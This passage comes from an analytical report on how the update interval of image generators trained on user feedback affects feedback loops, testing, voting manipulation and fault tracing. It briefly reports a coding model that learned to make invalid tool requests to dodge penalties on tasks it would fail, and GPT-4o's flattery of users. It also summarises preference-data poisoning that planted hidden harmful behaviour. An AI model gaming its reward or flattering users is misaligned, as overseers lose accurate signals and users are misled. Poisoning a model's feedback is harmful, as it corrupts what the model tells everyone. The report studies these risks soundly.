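These papers do not show that any deployed image generator has followed this path. Wei and Zhang write that some services train new models on the outputs users select, but they mention this as background and don't test it. Ferbach and colleagues give the most concrete example, tracing Midjourney images into JourneyDB, a public dataset. Midjourney made four pictures for a prompt such as "butterfly going to the bathroom", a user chose one to upscale, and only the upscaled picture entered the dataset. Anyone who trains on JourneyDB is therefore training on the choices of Midjourney's users.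 This forms part of a feedback loop, possibly across several companies and without anyone planning it, but it isn't evidence that Midjourney retrained its own model on those pictures.

To demonstrate a full loop, a developer would have to disclose that, for several versions in a row, it trained each version on images users had picked from the previous one. Outsiders could then run the same broad prompts on each version and check whether the favoured styles kept becoming more common.

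## Which risks depend on how often the model is updated?

Suppose a company shortens the time between updates but keeps the feedback, the reward and the amount of training in each round the same. In the two-style example, where users pick style A in 60% of mixed pairs, style A still passes 95% of the output in the fourteenth round, and only the date changes.

| Update interval | Time taken by fourteen rounds |
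|---|---|
| Five hours, Composer's fastest pace | Just under three days |
| One day | Two weeks |
| One week | About three months |
| Six months | Seven years |

The end state is the same in every row. But over seven years, staff have time to compare versions, users can complain or leave, and the company may replace the model. At one round a day, most of the narrowing would happen before a two-week trial ended.

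### Frequency and size

The table is based on the assumption that a daily update changes the model as much as a half-yearly one, which is unlikely. Each of Kuaishou's daily updates, for example, changes its notification model only slightly. One large batch can change a model more than hundreds of small ones.

Suppose a model first produces styles A and B equally often, users prefer A by 60:40, and each tuning run starts from the last release. An ideal run with a penalty of β for departing from its starting model multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(d/β), where d is about 0.4 for this preference.

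| Schedule | β in each run | A's share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One run a year | 0.1 | 98% |
| One run a day | 100 | 81% |
| One run a day | 1 | Over 99.9%, passing 95% on the eighth day |

A company that updates its generator once a year can end the year with one that produces a narrower range of images than the generator of a company that makes small changes every day. An outsider who knows only that a company retrains nightly therefore can't tell how quickly its model is drifting.

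The company also chooses how far back the feedback used in each update goes. A nightly update can use last night's votes or those of the past six months, and the choice greatly affects the risks from organised voting and passing fashions.

### Models that change their own data

Performative prediction is the theory of models that change the data they later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The curation loop is similar, because users can pick only from images the current model has made.

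In the theory, a company trains a model on the data that the current version produces, deploys the result and repeats. A version is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same version back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable version if

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model's weights.
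- γ measures how sharply the training error curves upwards as the weights move away from their best values.
- β limits how much the slope of that error can change when the data or the weights change slightly. It is unrelated to the tuning penalty of the same name.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable version by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. The formula doesn't include the time between rounds, so shortening that time affects stability only if it changes ε, β or γ.

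A simple example has a model estimate an average that rises when the model publishes its estimate:

new average = 10 + ε × published estimate

The limit γ/β is 1 here. With ε at 0.5, an estimate that starts at 10 goes to 15, then 17.5, and settles at 20. With ε at 1, it rises by 10 in every round and never settles.

Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so full retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A model that moved only a small part of the way each time would hover near a half, so in this case the size of the update matters more than the interval between updates. Something similar could happen to an image generator if users clicked watercolours only while they were rare.

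A stable version can still be bad. For example, a generator that makes only airplanes is stable if it trains on the images users pick from its output, because they can only pick airplanes. The theory also assumes that the error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which isn't true of large image generators. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by measuring sensitivity through a model's predictions instead of its weights, but its results are for classifiers.

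Two results from 2026 make runaway feedback look less likely. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add data that the model can't influence. If such data makes up at least a share s of every round, the condition becomes

ε < γ / ((1 − s) × β)

If half the data comes from outside, the model can influence the other half twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. Reference data has a similar protective effect in the curation loop.

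Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can recover quality even when the model's influence is stronger than that of quality itself. In one example, a video site shows videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, which raises the time people actually spend on them:

watch time = a × quality + b × predicted watch time

If a is 1 and b is 2, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, so that each round gives

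new prediction = (a × quality + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

With δ at 4, each round shrinks the influence of the starting predictions to 40% of its previous size, leaving about 1% after five rounds. The predictions settle at a third of each video's quality, so the best videos rank highest.

That ranking depends on b being the same for every item. In Hardt's version where b varies, the prediction settles at a × quality / (1 + δ − b). If two pictures are equally good but b is 1 for a quiet one and 3 for a glossy one, the glossy picture ends up with twice the score. The result applies to models that predict reactions, such as selectors and reward models, but not directly to the generator that draws the pictures.

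### Deploying after every step or after many

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a theoretical comparison of live updating and batched retraining. Under the paper's "greedy" schedule, the company deploys a new model after every training step, and each step uses one new example. Under the "lazy" schedule, the company takes many steps on data from the same deployed version before releasing the next.

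They found that greedy deployment generally works better when the model has little influence on its data, and lazy deployment when it has a lot. In the example of the published average, with ε at 0.9, every greedy step moves the target almost as far as it moves the model. The pull towards the stable value is therefore a tenth as strong as it would be without feedback, while the noise in each example is unchanged. A lazy model first fits the current average closely, so each release removes about a tenth of the remaining distance to the stable value. When ε is close to zero, the target hardly moves, so waiting achieves little.

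Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, who change details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. The limit γ/β was about 0.01. Greedy deployment did better at an ε of 0.001. Lazy deployment did much better, with many fewer releases, at an ε of 100, which is far beyond the range the proofs cover.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also give bounds on how many releases each schedule needs. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its size takes about 100 times as many greedy releases, but only about ten times as many lazy ones if the number of training steps between releases grows with the square of the release number. They note that each release also burdens society, because people must adapt to the new model.

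For image generators, this suggests waiting longer between updates when most of the feedback is about pictures the current model made. Midjourney's rating parties often used unrepresentative images, so the current model probably influenced those votes less. But the comparison measures how quickly a model reaches a stable point, not how much harm it does on the way. None of these papers estimates ε for an image generator.

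People also take time to react to a new version. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models the public's response as depending on its earlier state, with some groups adapting faster than others. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a simulation, waiting several rounds and retraining on their combined data converged faster than retraining every round or waiting without combining the data. A company that retrains before its users have adjusted to the previous version may be learning from a temporary reaction.

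### Time to test

If a company changes a model's weights continuously, testers have no fixed version to examine before users get it. Of all the risks, this one depends most directly on the time between updates. Companies can still test a model they update often. Cursor, for example, fits its tests of Composer into the five-hour cycle. The interval mainly limits how long each test can take, and the company chooses whether to test before release.

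That limit matters most for rare faults. If one picture in 1,000 has a serious fault, testers need about 3,000 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing it. A team that checks 500 pictures a day would need six days. A company that releases a model twice a year can easily fit that in, but one that releases every night would need six times as many reviewers or would have to rely on automatic checks, which may miss faults they weren't trained to find.

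Trials with users have the same problem, since a model that updates nightly changes fourteen times during a two-week trial. Taobao avoided this by comparing a model that kept updating with one that didn't. Such a trial can show whether daily updating works on average, but it provides little evidence about any one version.

More time between updates doesn't guarantee better testing. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but it didn't test for flattery. A slower schedule would have helped only if the company had used the extra time to do so.

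### How far a fault spreads

The harm from a faulty version depends on how many people receive it and how long the company takes to notice. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. Tay shows how quickly users can push a public system into harmful behaviour, though a chatbot can also repeat what people tell it without a change to its weights.

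Faults in batched releases can spread as fast as faults from real-time learning, and GPT-4o's flattery is an example. Suppose a service has a million daily users and takes three days to spot a fault. A full release causes three million user-days of exposure, while a release to 1% of users causes 30,000. Exposure here depends on how many users get the release and how long the fault goes unnoticed, not on how often the model is updated.

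Updating a model more often creates more chances for a mistake. If each release has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 1% with two releases and 84% with daily releases. To match the 1% risk, a company releasing daily would need to reduce the chance per release to less than 0.003%. Small changes should be less likely to cause serious faults, but no source here measures whether they are that much safer.

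Frequent updates can also mean that faults are fixed sooner. A company that can release a new version in hours can usually withdraw one as quickly, and going back to the previous day's weights loses only a day of learning. After restoring the old weights, the company also has to remove the faulty version's feedback from its logs, or the next version may learn the same behaviour.

Jackson and colleagues describe a fault that Cursor found in live training. Composer, the model, often uses tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid tool request. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid requests as bad examples.

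Jackson and colleagues consider such reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulations, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores feedback. They also argue that it is easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice it. They add that feedback on the current model is less likely to cause over-optimisation than feedback on older versions. These arguments come from a company that sells the product, and they don't include a comparison with a slower update schedule.

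The argument that users will object to a model's faults is weaker for images than for code. Someone whose program doesn't run will object, but someone who receives a slightly glossier picture may like it. Frequent retraining can therefore strengthen faults that please users as quickly as it corrects faults that annoy them.

### Votes in a short window

An organised group has more influence when each update uses fewer votes. If 1,000 people vote the same way, they make up 0.1% of a batch of a million votes but 20% of a batch of 5,000. In the two-style example, the group needs just over a sixth of the votes to make the less popular style win, so it would change the result of the smaller batch but barely affect the larger one.

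The effect wouldn't last unless the group kept voting. If it captured one round when the styles were level, style A would fall to 49% of the output instead of rising to 55%, and the next round of honest votes would take it to 54%. To win every batch of 5,000, the group would have to cast 200,000 votes in every million, the same 20% share as before. Short windows reduce the number of votes needed for a brief distortion, but not for lasting control. A company could avoid the problem by updating every day on six months of votes.

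Some attacks need a much smaller share. *SAFER* (2025) cites studies of language models in which corrupting 0.5% of the preference data planted a hidden harmful behaviour, and reversing 0.3% of the recorded choices was enough to manipulate a model. In a batch of a million, that is 3,000 to 5,000 votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and up or down votes, could lastingly change what a language model told everyone, including by adding false financial news. These attacks work whenever the company trains on the votes, so retraining less often doesn't prevent them.

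Image models are open to the same kind of attack. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) surveyed 14 popular image models released since mid-2023 and concluded that training on human preferences had become standard. It also described how corrupted preference pairs can bias the reward. The attack works only if someone can get corrupted choices into the company's data, an assumption the paper says it can't verify.

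A short interval between updates lets attackers learn faster. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies people who adapt their attack while a model is still learning. If a generator changes every night, attackers can see the effect of their votes the next day and try again 365 times a year, compared with twice a year if it changes every six months.

Ordinary users may also time their actions to exploit a system that reacts quickly. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes ride-share drivers who log off together to make drivers seem scarce, then return once the pricing program has raised fares. People who sell prompts in a particular style could likewise arrange a burst of likes before a nightly update.

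Zrnic and colleagues explain this by comparing how often each side changes its behaviour. If a company updates a spam filter every few months, spammers adapt to the current filter. If it retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do better by anticipating how the filter will react. The faster side ends up following the slower one. It isn't always harmful for users to lead, and in one standard model both sides do better when they do. The evidence comes from theory, simulations and other industries, so applying it to image generators is an inference.

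### Fads and noise

A company that trains only on the newest feedback can mistake a craze for a lasting change in taste, for example if one cartoon style gets 30% of likes for one week and none in any other.

| Feedback in the update that follows the craze | Share of likes for the cartoon style |
|---|---|
| The past week | 30% |
| The past 30 days | 7% |
| The past six months | Just over 1% |

The table depends on the age of the feedback, so a company could update its model every night and still fall in the last row. Some fast methods don't allow this. Cursor, for example, trains on reactions to the current version, so a short interval between updates also means a short window for collecting feedback.

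Lee and Zrnic prove a related result for data that changes for reasons outside the model's control. Their upper limit on the extra loss from always being slightly out of date grows with the total distance the best stable model moves from round to round. Retraining on the latest data works well when outside conditions change slowly, but poorly when they jump unpredictably. If a craze for the cartoon style lasts a week, a weekly update may add the style just as people lose interest. A daily update would follow the craze more closely and drop it sooner, so a shorter interval can sometimes help.

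Random noise also matters more in small batches. If two styles are equally popular, the measured share preferring one will typically be off by about five percentage points with 100 comparisons, and by about half a point with 10,000. A large service can collect enough feedback in a few hours, as Cursor does. A smaller one can change the model only slightly in each update, so that errors from different days partly cancel out.

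### Tracing a fault to an update

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe problems that Google engineers had running such systems. One of their principles, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that altering one input or setting can change how a model uses all the others. They say this applies both to full retraining in batches and to continuous learning. Under either schedule, a new source of likes could therefore change how a generator draws hands.

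Frequent updates give engineers more versions to search, but each version contains fewer changes. If a company updates its model daily and saves all 365 versions from a year, an engineer can find the one that introduced a lasting fault in about nine tests by repeatedly halving the range. For a 40-gigabyte generator, the copies would fill about 15 terabytes, which a large company can easily store. With one annual release, the engineer knows which version is at fault but may have to separate hundreds of combined changes. OpenAI faced this problem on a smaller scale with GPT-4o.

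Gradual drift is harder to trace because no single update is responsible. A style that gains a tenth of a point every day looks normal in each comparison with the previous version, so engineers have to compare the new model with a much older one.

Sculley and colleagues warn that feedback loops are harder to detect when they develop slowly, as they may when a company seldom updates its model. This is a drawback of long intervals, since few people will connect this year's pictures with a choice made four releases ago. They add that two systems can affect each other indirectly. If a selector changes hourly and the company trains its generator on the resulting clicks, an engineer may search the generator for the cause of a fault that began in the selector. The paper is based on practical experience and doesn't include an experiment comparing update intervals.

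### Harms that take months

Some effects appear too slowly for either frequent updates or ordinary trials to catch. Suppose a new look raises use of a service by 10% at first, but people tire of it. The effect falls by one percentage point a week until use is 5% below its original level, and then stays there. A two-week trial would show a gain of about 9%, but the average over the first year would be a loss of nearly 3%.

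Daily retraining wouldn't necessarily correct a drift toward glossy pictures. Clicks show which of today's pictures people prefer, but not whether they would rather use a different service. People who leave also stop clicking, so more and more of the feedback comes from people who like the new look. Changes in taste are even harder to detect, because people who have come to expect glossy pictures will sincerely approve of them.

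*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) explains that with earlier methods, developers would have to wait many rounds after each release for the population to settle before they could measure a model's long-term effect. It proposes and experimentally tests a way to estimate that effect without waiting, but applying it to people's taste in pictures would require a reliable model of how taste changes. A more direct method is to keep a small random group of users on an old version for a year and compare how often they and other users return. A company could do this whether it updates the main model daily or twice a year.

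The table sorts the risks by what would happen if a company changed only its update interval.

| Risk | Mechanism | Does it depend on the interval? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation and lost variety in one round | Training favours pictures that the reward model overrates | No | Strong: experiments on several open image models |
| Narrowing over many rounds | Each version learns from picks among the last version's pictures | Only the speed does | Moderate: proofs and experiments with tiny pictures |
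| Retraining that doesn't settle | The model changes its own data too strongly | Partly: longer batches help when its influence is strong, frequent updates when it is weak | Moderate: proofs and simulations by Perdomo and colleagues and by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, but not on image generators |
| Too little testing | The next version is due before slow tests can finish | Yes for the length of tests, no for what they measure | Moderate: company accounts and arithmetic |
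| Harm before anyone notices | A faulty version reaches many people before staff react | Partly: more releases give more chances for faults, but can also bring faster repairs | Weak: Tay and GPT-4o show fast spread, without comparing intervals |
| Organised votes | A group supplies a large share of a small batch | Yes, if each update uses only recent votes | Moderate for attacks on feedback; arithmetic only for the effect of short windows |
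| Users who anticipate updates | People act to provoke a reaction from the system | Yes | Weak for images: theory and the ride-share case |
| Fads and noise | A short window makes brief or random changes look important | Yes, if each update uses only recent feedback | Moderate in theory, untested on image generators |
| Faults that are hard to trace | Many small changes, or one large release that combines them | Partly, and in both directions | Weak: engineers' experience and argument |
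| Fatigue and changed taste | Effects appear only after months | Hardly | Weak: theory and argument, with no long trial |
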